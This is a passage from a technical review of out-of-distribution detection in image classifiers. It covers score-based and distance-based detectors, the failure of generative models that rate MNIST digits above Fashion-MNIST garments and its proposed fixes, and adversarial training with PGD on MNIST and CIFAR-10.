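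One weakness of the energy score is that it depends on the overall level of the logits, which ordinary training does not directly control because the loss depends only on the probabilities. *TriScore* (2026) also points out that some classes get systematically larger logits even when the evidence in the image is no stronger, so it subtracts each class's average logit, measured on familiar images, before calculating the energy. An even simpler alternative to softmax is the largest logit itself, which is 4 in the example.

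*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) introduced ODIN, which keeps the largest softmax probability as its score but first raises the temperature T, often to 1,000, and slightly alters the image.

Raising the temperature makes the score depend less on how the smaller logits are arranged. Suppose a network gives a photograph of a dog logits of 5 for dog, 4 for cat and −3 for truck, and gives an unfamiliar photograph 5, 0.5 and 0.5. At T = 1, the dog's confidence is only 0.73, because cat is a plausible alternative, while the unfamiliar photograph gets 0.98. At T = 1,000, both get about 0.3343, because the score depends almost entirely on the average gap between the largest logit and the others, which is 4.5 in both cases. Liang and colleagues found that this gap tends to be larger for familiar images, so a high temperature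 helps the detector.

The change to the image is

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log max pᵢ(x; T))

where ∇ₓ is the gradient, which gives the effect of each pixel on the score. Each pixel moves by ε in whichever direction raises the network's confidence in its current answer. This is an adversarial attack in reverse. The logarithm of the score rises by roughly ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values, and in their experiments that sum was usually larger for familiar images. The adjustment costs an extra run through the network and a gradient calculation for each image.

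With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and crops from TinyImageNet as the unfamiliar one, ODIN cut FPR95 from 0.347 to 0.043 on a DenseNet (a network in which each layer receives the outputs of many earlier ones). The improvement was smaller on a wide residual network, from 0.389 to 0.234. Liang and colleagues chose T and ε separately for each unfamiliar set, using 1,000 of its images. They report that the choice of tuning images hardly mattered, but in real use there may be no examples of the unfamiliar inputs to tune on.

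### Distances between features

The values that an inner layer produces for an image are its features, written φ(x) below. A detector can store the features of the training images and measure how far a new image lies from them. The Mahalanobis score uses the distance to the nearest class average:

s(x) = −minₖ (φ(x) − μₖ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (φ(x) − μₖ)

Here μₖ is the average feature vector of class k, and C is a covariance matrix, which describes how much the features vary around their class averages and in which directions. Dividing by C gives more weight to deviations in directions where familiar images hardly vary. If the standard deviation is 1 in one direction and 0.1 in another, moving by 0.5 adds 0.25 to the squared distance in the first direction and 25 in the second.

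The Mahalanobis score works best if each class forms a roughly Gaussian cloud and all the clouds have the same shape. The nearest-neighbour score, which is the negative distance from φ(x) to the k-th closest training image, makes no such assumption. Sjögren and Trygg (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Example Detection in Deep Neural Networks Using Distance to Modelled Embedding*, propose a third distance, DIME. They find the main directions in which the training features vary, keep enough to account for 99% of the variation, and measure how much of a new image's features those directions cannot reproduce.

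Distance detectors also depend on the choice of layer. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output*, Abdelzad, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) argue that the last layers are a poor choice because training shapes them to separate the known classes from each other, rather than from everything else. Their detector learns a boundary around the training images' features in an early layer.

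### Disagreement between predictions

Networks trained on the same data often disagree about an unfamiliar image. An ensemble averages the probabilities of M networks that start from different random weights,

p̄ = (p⁽¹⁾ + … + p⁽ᴹ⁾) / M

and uses either the largest entry of p̄ or its negative entropy as the score. If two networks are certain of different digits, the average gives each digit only 0.5. MC-dropout needs just one network but several runs, and Sjögren and Trygg used 30 per image. This takes 30 times the computation, and the original training must have included dropout.

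### Why confidence can grow far from the training data

If the logits 4, 1 and 0 all grow tenfold, to 40, 10 and 0, the confidence rises from 0.94 to within about one part in ten trillion of 1, and the energy score rises from 4.07 to 40. By both scores, the image now appears much more familiar. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that something similar happens in ReLU networks, a common type whose non-linear step replaces negative values with zero, when the pixel values of almost any input are multiplied by a large enough number.

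1. As long as no unit in the network switches between zero and a positive value, the whole network is one linear formula, with logits z = Vx + a. The network therefore divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, each with its own V and a.
2. Multiply the input x by a growing number α. The point αx moves outwards in a straight line. Because the regions are convex, the line cannot leave a region and come back to it. There are only finitely many regions, so the line must eventually enter one and stay there.
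3. In that last region, the logits are αVx + a. The gaps between them grow in proportion to α, apart from a constant, so the probability of the class with the fastest-growing logit approaches 1.

The result also covers convolutional layers, shortcut connections, leaky ReLU and the usual kinds of pooling. It requires that no two rows of V are identical, since the scores of two classes with identical rows could stay tied however large the input grows. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition. More importantly, the theorem also requires that the input can grow without limit. Pixel values are bounded, so it does not apply directly to valid images.

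Hein and colleagues tested this effect in practice by multiplying images of uniform noise by the smallest factor α that gave 99.9% confidence. The median α was only 1.5 for an MNIST network and 8.1 for a CIFAR-10 network. When they clipped the scaled images back to the valid pixel range, the MNIST network still had over 95% confidence on 98.7% of them, and the CIFAR-10 network on 99.9%.

Raising the temperature T cannot solve the problem, because a larger α offsets any fixed T. The energy score also fails if the largest logit keeps rising along the line, although it would flag the input if all the logits fell. Distances between features should work better, because features are also linear in the last region and move steadily away from those of the training images unless they stop changing there. The theorem does not hold for all classifiers. Hein and colleagues prove that radial basis function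 networks, which add up contributions from stored training points, give nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from the data, because each contribution fades with distance.

Their remedy for ReLU networks is to train on noise as well as digits. The simpler version, CEDA, minimises

average loss on the training images + λ · average of log(max pᵢ) on noise images

The second term is lowest when all classes have equal probability. With λ = 1, half of each training batch is noise, made from shuffled training images or random pixels and then blurred. The stronger version, ACET, alters each noise image to raise the network's confidence as much as possible without changing any pixel by more than 0.3, then trains on the altered image. The table shows the AUROC of the largest softmax probability after each kind of training.

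| Familiar set | Unfamiliar set | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 0.972 | 0.994 | 0.998 |
| MNIST | EMNIST | 0.883 | 0.895 | 0.912 |
| MNIST | Noise altered to raise confidence | 0.031 | 0.998 | 0.992 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.850 | 0.978 | 0.981 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.856 | 0.850 | 0.852 |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise altered to raise confidence | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0.999 |

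CEDA appears to be enough on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 it fails completely against altered noise, and only ACET works. Neither helps to separate CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, which fits Valdenegro-Toro's general objection that a detector trained on unfamiliar data learns to recognise the kind it has seen and may fail on others. The theorem still applies to networks trained with ACET. The median α needed for 99.9% confidence rose to about 3 × 10¹⁵ on MNIST, but only to 45.3 on CIFAR-10. ACET raised the error rate on MNIST only slightly, from 0.51% to 0.66%, or 15 more misread digits.

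### Which images are hard to tell from digits?

The largest softmax probability is the only score that most papers report, so it is useful for comparing unfamiliar sets. The three networks in the next table were all trained on MNIST but differ in design and accuracy. Hendrycks and Gimpel used a fully connected network that misclassified 1.69% of test digits. Hein and colleagues used a convolutional LeNet with 0.51% error, and Abdelzad and colleagues used a small convolutional network with 0.78% error.

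| Unfamiliar set | Hendrycks and Gimpel | Hein and colleagues | Abdelzad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| notMNIST (letters in computer fonts) | 0.85 | – | – |
| EMNIST | – | 0.883 | – |
| Omniglot (handwritten characters from 50 alphabets) | 0.96 | – | 0.976 |
| Fashion-MNIST | – | 0.972 | 0.981 |
| CIFAR-10 in grey | 0.95 | 0.996 | – |
| Gaussian noise | 0.90 | – | 0.989 |
| Uniform noise | 0.99 | – | 0.981 |

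Letters, both handwritten and computer-drawn, are the hardest images to detect as unfamiliar. Some have nearly the same shape as a digit, so no detector could reach a perfect score of 1 at separating the two sets. A convolutional network allows grey photographs to be detected almost perfectly. Results on noise vary between networks. Gaussian noise was harder to detect than Omniglot for one network and easier for another, so a good result on noise from a single network means little.

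Detecting Fashion-MNIST images looks nearly solved when measured by AUROC, but less so by FPR95, the share of garments accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of digits. This share was 12.1% for Hein and colleagues' network and 6.8% for Abdelzad and colleagues' network. Abdelzad and colleagues' early-layer detector cut their 6.8% to 0.4% and raised the AUROC to 0.991. However, they had used Fashion-MNIST to choose the layer, so this was not a fully independent test. On CIFAR-10, four different unfamiliar sets all led them to choose the same layer.

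Results on this pair have changed little since then. Valdenegro-Toro reported an AUROC of 0.97 with MC-dropout in 2026, about the same as plain softmax reached eight years earlier, and ensembles gave very similar results. A new method has almost no room to improve on softmax here, at least by AUROC.

### Comparing methods on digits and photographs

Separate papers use different networks and tuning, so their results don't isolate the effect of the method. Yang and colleagues removed much of this variation in OpenOOD by running more than 30 methods under common settings, with LeNet for MNIST and ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network, for CIFAR-10. The AUROCs below are averages over several unfamiliar sets. For MNIST, the near sets are notMNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and the far sets are textures and photographs. For CIFAR-10, the near sets are CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and the far sets are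 MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, textures and places. The last two columns cover held-out classes, where six classes are familiar and the other four are unfamiliar.

| Method | MNIST, near | MNIST, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | MNIST, four classes held out | CIFAR-10, four classes held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 0.915 | 0.985 | 0.869 | 0.896 | 0.962 | 0.853 |
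| Largest logit | 0.925 | 0.991 | 0.861 | 0.888 | 0.980 | 0.848 |
| Energy | 0.908 | 0.988 | 0.874 | 0.889 | 0.981 | 0.849 |
| ODIN | 0.924 | 0.990 | 0.775 | 0.819 | 0.980 | 0.721 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.980 | 0.981 | 0.665 | 0.888 | 0.898 | 0.429 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.965 | 0.967 | 0.905 | 0.928 | 0.975 | 0.869 |
| MC-dropout | 0.915 | 0.971 | 0.873 | 0.904 | 0.962 | 0.845 |
| Ensemble | 0.961 | 0.994 | 0.906 | 0.932 | 0.972 | 0.878 |

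All eight methods score between 0.967 and 0.994 on the far sets for MNIST. Yang and colleagues ran each method only once, so differences of a few thousandths could easily be due to chance. Scores on the near sets vary more, from 0.908 to 0.980. These are averages over Fashion-MNIST and notMNIST, and they probably hide a large difference between the two. If softmax scored about 0.975 on Fashion-MNIST, as in the other papers, it must have scored about 0.855 on notMNIST to average 0.915, which is very close to the 0.85 that Hendrycks and Gimpel found. Most of the near sets' difficulty would then come from the letters in notMNIST.

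The Mahalanobis score is the best of the eight at separating MNIST from its near sets and the worst at separating CIFAR-10 from its near sets. Its results also vary with the network and the layer. Abdelzad and colleagues calculated it close to the output of their MNIST network and got only 0.869 against Fashion-MNIST, well below plain softmax. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and TinyImageNet as the unfamiliar one, they got 0.909 on VGG-16 and 0.738 on ResNet-44.

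The large gains that Liang and colleagues reported for ODIN on CIFAR-10 were less general than they seemed. In Yang and colleagues' tests, ODIN is much worse than softmax on CIFAR-10 and slightly better on MNIST. Differences in the networks and tuning may explain part of this. Yang and colleagues tried only five common values for each method's settings, while Liang and colleagues searched a much finer grid for every unfamiliar set.

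Nearest neighbours and ensembles do well on the near sets for both digits and photographs, but they take very different amounts of time. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, the ensemble took 15,380 seconds, including training, while nearest neighbours took 85 seconds on an already trained network.

Some methods outside the table have even more uneven results. One, which compares correlations between features in the hidden layers, scored highest on MNIST's far sets, at 0.998, but only 0.739 on its near sets. Eight methods that change how the classifier is trained, without using extra data, ranged from 0.425 to 0.939 on MNIST's near sets, so at least one was worse than guessing. PixMix, which blends training images with complex pictures such as fractals, was the best method on CIFAR-10's near sets, at 0.931, and also did well on MNIST's, at 0.937. Yang and colleagues conclude that methods applied to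 a finished network generally do no worse than those that need special training. The ranking of the finished-network methods changes again on ImageNet, a collection of much larger photographs.

### Holding out classes from the same data set

On MNIST, softmax scores detect held-out digits better than the near sets, notMNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with an AUROC of 0.962 against 0.915 for the two sets together. This is despite the held-out digits sharing the familiar digits' background and processing. A classifier that has learned six digits is evidently quite unsure about the other four. Scores based on logits do better still, at 0.98.

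The same change makes the task harder for the Mahalanobis score, whose AUROC falls from 0.980 on the near sets to 0.898 on held-out digits. On held-out CIFAR-10 classes it is 0.429, so an image from an unknown class is more likely than not to lie closer to a known class than a familiar test image does. Much of the score's success on the near sets for MNIST probably came from differences in how the images look, which are missing when the unknown classes come from the same dataset.

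ODIN also helps little with new classes from the same source as the training images. Liang and colleagues trained a DenseNet on 80 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 and used the other 20 as the unfamiliar set. ODIN raised the AUROC only from 0.766 to 0.778, and FPR95 stayed above 0.8. For the same network, it raised the AUROC against TinyImageNet crops from 0.834 to 0.962. A method's improvement on images from another source is therefore a poor guide to how well it handles new classes from the same source.

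Sjögren and Trygg held out sandals, sneakers and ankle boots from Fashion-MNIST and trained a small convolutional network on the remaining seven classes, reaching 90.2% accuracy. They then tested it on the held-out shoes, MNIST digits, altered garments and noise. They report the area under the precision-recall curve rather than AUROC; both have a maximum of 1. Most of the distance methods scored above 0.95 on the shoes. This test is easier than holding out a digit, because shoes differ from shirts and trousers much more than one digit differs from another.

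The digits were much harder to detect, with scores between 0.61 and 0.73. With 7,000 familiar garments and 10,000 digits, guessing would score 0.41 if the garments are the positive group and 0.59 if the digits are, so these results are moderate at best. The Mahalanobis scores based on class averages missed noise completely, and softmax and MC-dropout failed on noise in which every pixel is fully dark or fully bright. Such images lie at the corners of the allowed pixel range, where Hein and colleagues' result gives some reason to expect misplaced confidence.

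The difficulty of a pair therefore depends on which set the classifier learned. A network that has learned digits can easily detect garments, but this network, which had learned garments, had trouble detecting digits. Detectors built on models of image probability fail even more severely when garments are the learned set and digits the unfamiliar one.

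## Why do models of image probability rate digits above the clothes they were trained on?

A generative model learns, without labels, how probable different images are. When trained on the garments in Fashion-MNIST, it assigns almost any MNIST digit a higher probability than the garments, so flagging improbable images as unfamiliar fails badly. The most convincing explanation is that these models learn mainly to predict pixels from their neighbours, which is even easier for digits than for garments. Using the ratio of two models' probabilities corrects the error on this pair of datasets, but it requires guessing what unfamiliar images look like.

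### How a model assigns a probability to an image

An autoregressive model such as PixelCNN goes through the pixels in a fixed order and predicts each from the earlier ones:

log p(x) = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x₇₈₄ | x₁, …, x₇₈₃)

A pixel contributes −0.01 bits to an image's log-likelihood if the model assigns its correct value a probability of 0.99, and −6.6 bits if that probability is 0.01. A large black background is easy to predict, so it lowers the total very little.

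A normalizing flow is an invertible function f that turns an image x into a list of numbers z of the same length. Training adjusts f so that the z of training images roughly follow a simple distribution, usually a standard normal. The formula is

log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

where the last term, the volume term, measures how much f stretches the space around x. Two well-known flows, RealNVP and Glow, consist of coupling layers. Each layer leaves half of the values unchanged and uses a network to calculate from them a shift t and a scale s for each of the others, which become (x + t) · exp(s). The layer's volume term is then just the sum of the s values.

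A flow assigns each image a density, which is probability per unit of volume and can exceed 1, while PixelCNN assigns a true probability. Researchers call both the likelihood. They often report it as bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values in the image, so a lower figure means a more likely image.

### Digits above garments, house numbers above animals

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow on two image sets and measured the likelihood it assigned to images from other sets.

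| Glow trained on | Training images | Test images from the same set | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.902 | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.386 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) |

The gap between garments and digits is 1.125 bits per pixel, or 882 bits for a whole image, so the density of a typical digit is about 2⁸⁸² times that of a typical garment. The whole distribution of digit scores is shifted, so a few odd images do not explain the gap. PixelCNN showed the same reversal on both pairs of datasets, as did a variational autoencoder, which compresses images into short codes and only approximates the likelihood. Glow also rated house numbers above its training images when it was trained on celebrity faces or ImageNet photographs. Averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models made almost no difference on CIFAR-10, and stopping the training early would not have helped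 either.

The reversal occurs when the models are trained on clothes, but not when they are trained on digits. In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) report an AUROC of 0.108 for RealNVP and 0.133 for Glow when the flows were trained on clothes and had to detect digits as unfamiliar. Both flows scored above 0.999 with the sets exchanged, so testing only that arrangement would have made the method look nearly perfect.

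For RealNVP trained on garments, flagging the images with the highest likelihood instead of the lowest would raise the AUROC on digits from 0.108 to 0.892, but lower it on the letters of notMNIST from 0.721 to 0.279.

### The most likely image is not a typical one

Part of the puzzle comes from how probability behaves in spaces with many dimensions. Take a standard normal distribution with 784 dimensions, one for each pixel of a digit. At distance r from the origin, the log density in nats (units of the natural logarithm) is

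log p(x) = −392 · log(2π) − r² / 2

A standard Gaussian in 784 dimensions has its highest density at the origin, but its samples hardly ever come close to it. Each coordinate adds 1 on average to r², the squared distance from the origin, so a typical sample has r² ≈ 784 and lies about √784 = 28 units away. About 95% of samples lie between 26.6 and 29.4 units away. The log density at a typical sample is 784 / 2 = 392 nats lower than at the origin.

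A thin shell at distance 28 from the origin has 2⁷⁸³ times the volume of an equally thin shell at distance 14. The density at 28 is lower by 294 nats, a factor of only about 2⁴²⁴, so the outer shell still holds far more of the probability. A detector that flags only low densities would treat the origin as the most familiar point, although the distribution practically never produces it.

The region where nearly all samples fall is the *typical set*. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suggest that digits have a high likelihood under a garment model but lie outside its typical set. An all-black image had the highest density of any input tested on a Fashion-MNIST model, yet the model was never seen to generate one. Their test flags a batch of M images if

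| average of −log p(x) over the batch − average of −log p(x) over the training images | > ε

so a likelihood that is too high counts against a batch as much as one that is too low. Resampled batches of held-out familiar images set the threshold ε.

With Glow trained on garments, the test flagged 14% of batches of two digits and every batch of ten, while flagging about 2% of garment batches. It needs batches because the scores of single digits and garments overlap. Kirichenko and colleagues object that real inputs rarely arrive in batches that are entirely familiar or entirely unfamiliar. The test also fails if the model assigns similar likelihoods to two sets. With PixelCNN trained on garments, the test flagged only 1% of notMNIST batches, even with 25 letters in each.

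The shell at 28 units seems more like an analogy than an explanation, given another result from the same experiments. A variant of the test measured how far each image's z lay from that shell. It flagged 96% of batches of two notMNIST letters but no batches of digits, even with 25 digits in each. The digits' z values must therefore lie at about the usual distance from the origin, and their high likelihood must come from the volume term.

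### Contrast, complexity and black pixels

In their 2018 paper, Nalisnick and colleagues also suspected the volume term, which was clearly higher for house numbers than for CIFAR-10 photographs. They therefore trained a version of Glow whose volume term is the same for every image, and the reversal remained. For this version they derived an approximation for the gap between an unfamiliar set q and the training set p:

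gap ≈ ½ · trace[H · (Σ_q − Σ_p)]

Here Σ is the covariance of each set's pixels, and H describes how the log density curves around the average image. For this kind of flow, the relevant terms in H are negative for any weights, so a set with lower pixel variance gets a higher likelihood. The house numbers in SVHN have 11% to 21% less variance than CIFAR-10 in each colour channel. When the researchers moved either set's pixels towards mid-grey, its likelihood rose, just as density rises towards the centre of the normal distribution. The derivation assumes that both sets have the same average image, which is roughly true of SVHN and CIFAR-10 but less plausible for thin digits and garments that fill much of the frame.

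In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) attribute the difference in likelihood to image complexity instead, which they measure by how far a lossless compressor such as PNG can shrink an image. Across many data sets, the correlation between compressed size and log-likelihood was below −0.9 for models trained on CIFAR-10 and below −0.75 for models trained on Fashion-MNIST. When they averaged random noise over larger and larger blocks of pixels, the likelihood rose at every step.

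Neither experiment separates the effect of contrast from that of complexity. Averaging noise over blocks makes the image simpler but also lowers its contrast, because it moves every pixel towards mid-grey. Greying a photograph leaves fewer distinct pixel values and probably makes the image easier to compress.

In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) attribute the higher ratings to the background. They trained PixelCNN++ on clothes and found a correlation of 0.85 between an image's likelihood and its share of black pixels. Maps of each pixel's contribution showed that the background dominated the total for both clothes and digits. Digits are thinner and leave more background, so they score higher. This account fits the greyscale pair very well but overlaps with the complexity account, because black areas also compress well. Ren and colleagues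 found a similar effect in a model of bacterial DNA. Its likelihoods depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C in a sequence, which does little to identify the bacterium it came from.

### What a flow learns from garments

Kirichenko and colleagues looked at how the flow processes images, rather than at properties of the images such as contrast, complexity and background. A coupling layer gets a high likelihood by making its scales s large, but large scales also push z away from the origin, into regions of lower density. The layer avoids this penalty if its shift t nearly cancels the pixel's value, which requires predicting the pixel accurately. In the usual checkerboard arrangement, the layer predicts each pixel from inputs that include its neighbours. A network trained on garments learns that a pixel surrounded by black is probably black, and this holds for digits too.

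Hiding a pixel's neighbours is not enough to stop this. Kirichenko and colleagues built a flow whose layers predict one half of the image from the other. After training only on clothes, its second layer could still reproduce half of an MNIST digit almost perfectly, because the first layer had copied information about that half into the other half, which the second layer takes as input.

They then changed the flow to block both routes. In one version, the prediction network passed everything through a bottleneck of 10, 50 or 100 numbers. With all three sizes, the flow gave garments a higher likelihood than digits, and the two smaller sizes separated them more clearly. This is better evidence than a correlation because only the model changed. The change worked less well on colour images, where a flow trained on faces still rated house numbers slightly higher. The study covers only flows with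 coupling layers, but PixelCNN may fail for a similar reason, since it also predicts pixels from nearby ones.

The training objective does not rule out a model that rates digits above clothes. Kirichenko and colleagues prove that for any bounded density and any finite training set, another density exists with the same values on every training image and arbitrarily high values on any finite set of other images. Both densities fit the training data equally well, so which kind of solution training finds depends on the model's design. A flow trained with digits as negative examples can learn to give them a low likelihood, but this does not teach it to reject other unfamiliar image sets.

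Replacing the flow's pixel input with features from a classifier trained on ImageNet also helped, raising the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.06 to 0.73.

### Would a perfect model solve the problem?

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that it would not, because density depends on how the data are recorded. If an invertible function f re-encodes the images without losing information, the density changes to

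p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |det ∂f/∂x|

Suppose f squares every brightness value v between 0 and 1. The density is then divided by 2v for each pixel. This multiplies the density by 5 for a pixel at 0.1 and divides it by 1.8 for a pixel at 0.9, a ninefold difference. Over 784 pixels, the density of an image with every pixel at 0.1 rises by a factor of 9⁷⁸⁴ relative to that of an image with every pixel at 0.9. Both images are as unusual as before, but squaring can change which one has the higher density.

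Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable re-encoding of the data can give the points almost any ranking by density. Typicality tests have the same weakness, because another re-encoding can swap the densities of a normal point and an outlier while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. In one of their examples, about one pixel in a thousand is white and nearly all the others are shades of near-black. The white pixels look like the outliers, but the near-black ones are spread over a thousand times as much colour space, so the two groups have the same density. A detector that uses the exact density flags one particular dark grey and neither of the two groups.

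Le Lan and Dinh's argument shows that even a perfect density model cannot guarantee detection of unfamiliar images, but it does not imply that digits will get higher densities than clothes when images are represented by ordinary pixel values. It applies directly only to continuous densities, not to the probabilities that PixelCNN gives to whole-number pixel values, although Le Lan and Dinh point out that the choice of categories can be just as arbitrary. They also assume that the true density is above zero everywhere. If instead familiar and unfamiliar images never overlapped, a perfect model would give every unfamiliar image a density of zero, and the high ratings of digits would be due to imperfect models.

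*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) gives a simpler example. Familiar and unfamiliar data follow normal distributions with means of 0 and 2, respectively, and a standard deviation of 1. A model that matches the familiar data exactly has an AUROC of 0.86. A badly wrong model, with its mean far below zero, gets 0.92 because its density falls steadily as values increase, so it never flags a very low value as unfamiliar.

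### Ratios and other repairs

Glow trained on garments needs 1.833 bits per dimension for MNIST digits, but Glow trained on digits needs only 1.262. The garment model is therefore a poor model of digits, even though it rates them above garments. A single likelihood cannot reveal this, but a comparison with a second model can. Ren and colleagues use the score

s(x) = log p(x) − log p₀(x)

where p₀ comes from a background model with the same design, trained on garments in which random values have replaced some of the pixels. The noise destroys the shapes but leaves the general statistics, so the background's contribution roughly cancels. A ratio is also immune to Le Lan and Dinh's re-encodings, which change both densities by the same factor. They warn, however, that p₀ amounts to an explicit guess about how unfamiliar data are distributed.

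When Ren and colleagues tuned only the amount of noise, the ratio raised the AUROC on Fashion-MNIST against MNIST from 0.089 to 0.973. When they also tuned a penalty on large weights, it reached 0.994. They tuned on notMNIST, so the method had some help from unfamiliar images. For comparison, the softmax confidence of a classifier trained on the garments scored 0.734.

*Shaken, and Stirred* (2022) describes a separate implementation of the ratio that scored only slightly below the published figures, possibly because it used a simpler PixelCNN++. The improvement therefore does not depend on one team's code.

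Serrà and colleagues replace the background model with a compressor. Their score, with its sign flipped so that higher means more familiar, is the compressed size minus the model's code length, both in bits per dimension. Suppose a garment takes 3.5 bits per dimension with the compressor and 2.9 with the model, while a digit takes 1.5 and 1.8. The garment scores 0.6 and the digit −0.3, although the model alone assigns the digit a higher probability. The compressor requires no training and no unfamiliar images.

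A third fix, WAIC, trains several models and subtracts the variance of their log-likelihoods from the average. *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* (2021) lists an AUROC of 0.766 for WAIC on the greyscale pair, but Ren and colleagues got 0.221 with five models, and Nalisnick and colleagues also could not replicate WAIC's published performance.

*Multiscale Score Matching for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mahmood, Oliva and Styner, 2020) adds noise to an image at ten strengths and measures how steeply the log density changes around it at each one. The measurement at the weakest noise could not separate digits from garments, but all ten together could. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, may be less prone to the reversal. In *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*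 (2023), the plain likelihood bound already detected unfamiliar images better than chance.

| Score | Result from | Fashion-MNIST against MNIST | CIFAR-10 against SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, Glow | Kirichenko and colleagues | 0.133 | 0.055 |
| Likelihood, PixelCNN++ | Ren and colleagues | 0.089 | 0.095 |
| Likelihood ratio, PixelCNN++ | Ren and colleagues | 0.994 | 0.930 |
| Compressor correction, Glow | Serrà and colleagues | – | 0.950 |
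| Ten noise levels | Mahmood and colleagues | – | 0.955 to 0.991 |
| Likelihood bound, diffusion model | *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* | 0.784 | – |
| Likelihood ratios, diffusion model | *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* | 0.985 to 1.000 | – |

### Recent work and the value of the digit pair

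Researchers are still working on the paradox. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim, 2026) leaves the flow unchanged but disturbs each image before scoring it, with a stronger disturbance for images that are less similar to a stored bank of familiar ones. Familiar images then score higher than unfamiliar ones, even when the flow receives only meaningless noise in place of the image. Information about the image can then come only from the comparison with the bank, which suggests that detection depends much more on this comparison than on the flow.

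Other researchers are moving away from the likelihood of single images. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) tests whether a model's latent values, the z of a flow, fit the distribution they should follow. Bhumika K and colleagues object that most earlier fixes still reduce the model to one or a few numbers, so their test for batches keeps the responses from every step of the circuit.

The reversal also seems to depend on the kind of data. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) examines why it is rare in tables of measurements. Its rarity there fits an earlier result from Kirichenko and colleagues, whose flows reached AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.88 on two sets of particle-physics measurements. Neighbouring columns in such a table need not hold similar values, so a model can't use the shortcut that works for pixels.

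The greyscale pair was valuable for finding this failure because a model trained on clothes clearly should not rate digits as more probable. The same fault appeared in models of colour photographs. The pair is much less useful for choosing between repairs, because several now score 0.99 or higher on it. Harder pairs still show differences between them. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar one, the compressor correction raised Glow's AUROC from 0.582 to 0.736, but PixelCNN++'s only from 0.526 to 0.535.

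## How robust can a digit classifier be made, and why are digits easier than photographs?

A good digit classifier still gets about 94% of test images right when an attacker can change every pixel by up to 0.3 of the range from black to white, and nearly all of those correct answers are proven to withstand any such change. Photograph classifiers do much worse even when the changes are limited to a tenth of that size. Digits are easier mainly because almost every pixel is close to black or white, so rounding removes most of the attacker's changes. However, changes of up to 0.3 can turn some digits into other digits, and a classifier that keeps its original answer on those images is wrong. All these results concern classifying altered images correctly, not detecting them.

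### Training against an attacker

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the loss L small on average, where L measures how badly the network does on an image x with label y. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, train on the worst allowed version of each image instead:

minimise over θ the average of [ max L(θ, x + δ, y) over all changes δ with |δₖ| ≤ ε for every pixel k ]

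The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the defender's. Finding the inner maximum exactly takes far too long during training, so they approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD):

1. Start from a random point within the budget ε of the original image.
2. Calculate how each pixel affects the loss, and move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises it.
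3. If a pixel is now more than ε from its original value, or outside the range from 0 to 1, move it back to the limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then train the network on the resulting image with the original label. For MNIST, they used 40 steps of 0.01.

A single step of size ε takes much less computation, but training against it can fail completely. One CIFAR-10 network trained this way got 95.1% of images right against the one-step attack and 0.0% against PGD.

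PGD could still miss a much worse image somewhere within the budget. To test this, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points on several images, and the final losses were always close together. They conclude that other gradient-based attacks are unlikely to do much better, a conjecture that is well supported but not proven. They also found that resisting attacks takes a larger network than classifying clean images. Very small networks trained against PGD gave the same answer for every image.

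### Results against attacks

The table shows accuracy on the test images. The strongest attack on MNIST used 100 PGD steps from each of 20 starting points, and the strongest on CIFAR-10 used 20 steps.

| Training and test | MNIST, budget 0.3 | CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 (about 0.03) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, clean images | 99.2% | 95.2% |
| Ordinary training, attacked images | 6.4% (one step) | 3.5% (20 steps) |
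| Adversarial training, clean images | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| Adversarial training, one-step attack | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| Adversarial training, strongest attack | 89.3% | 45.8% |

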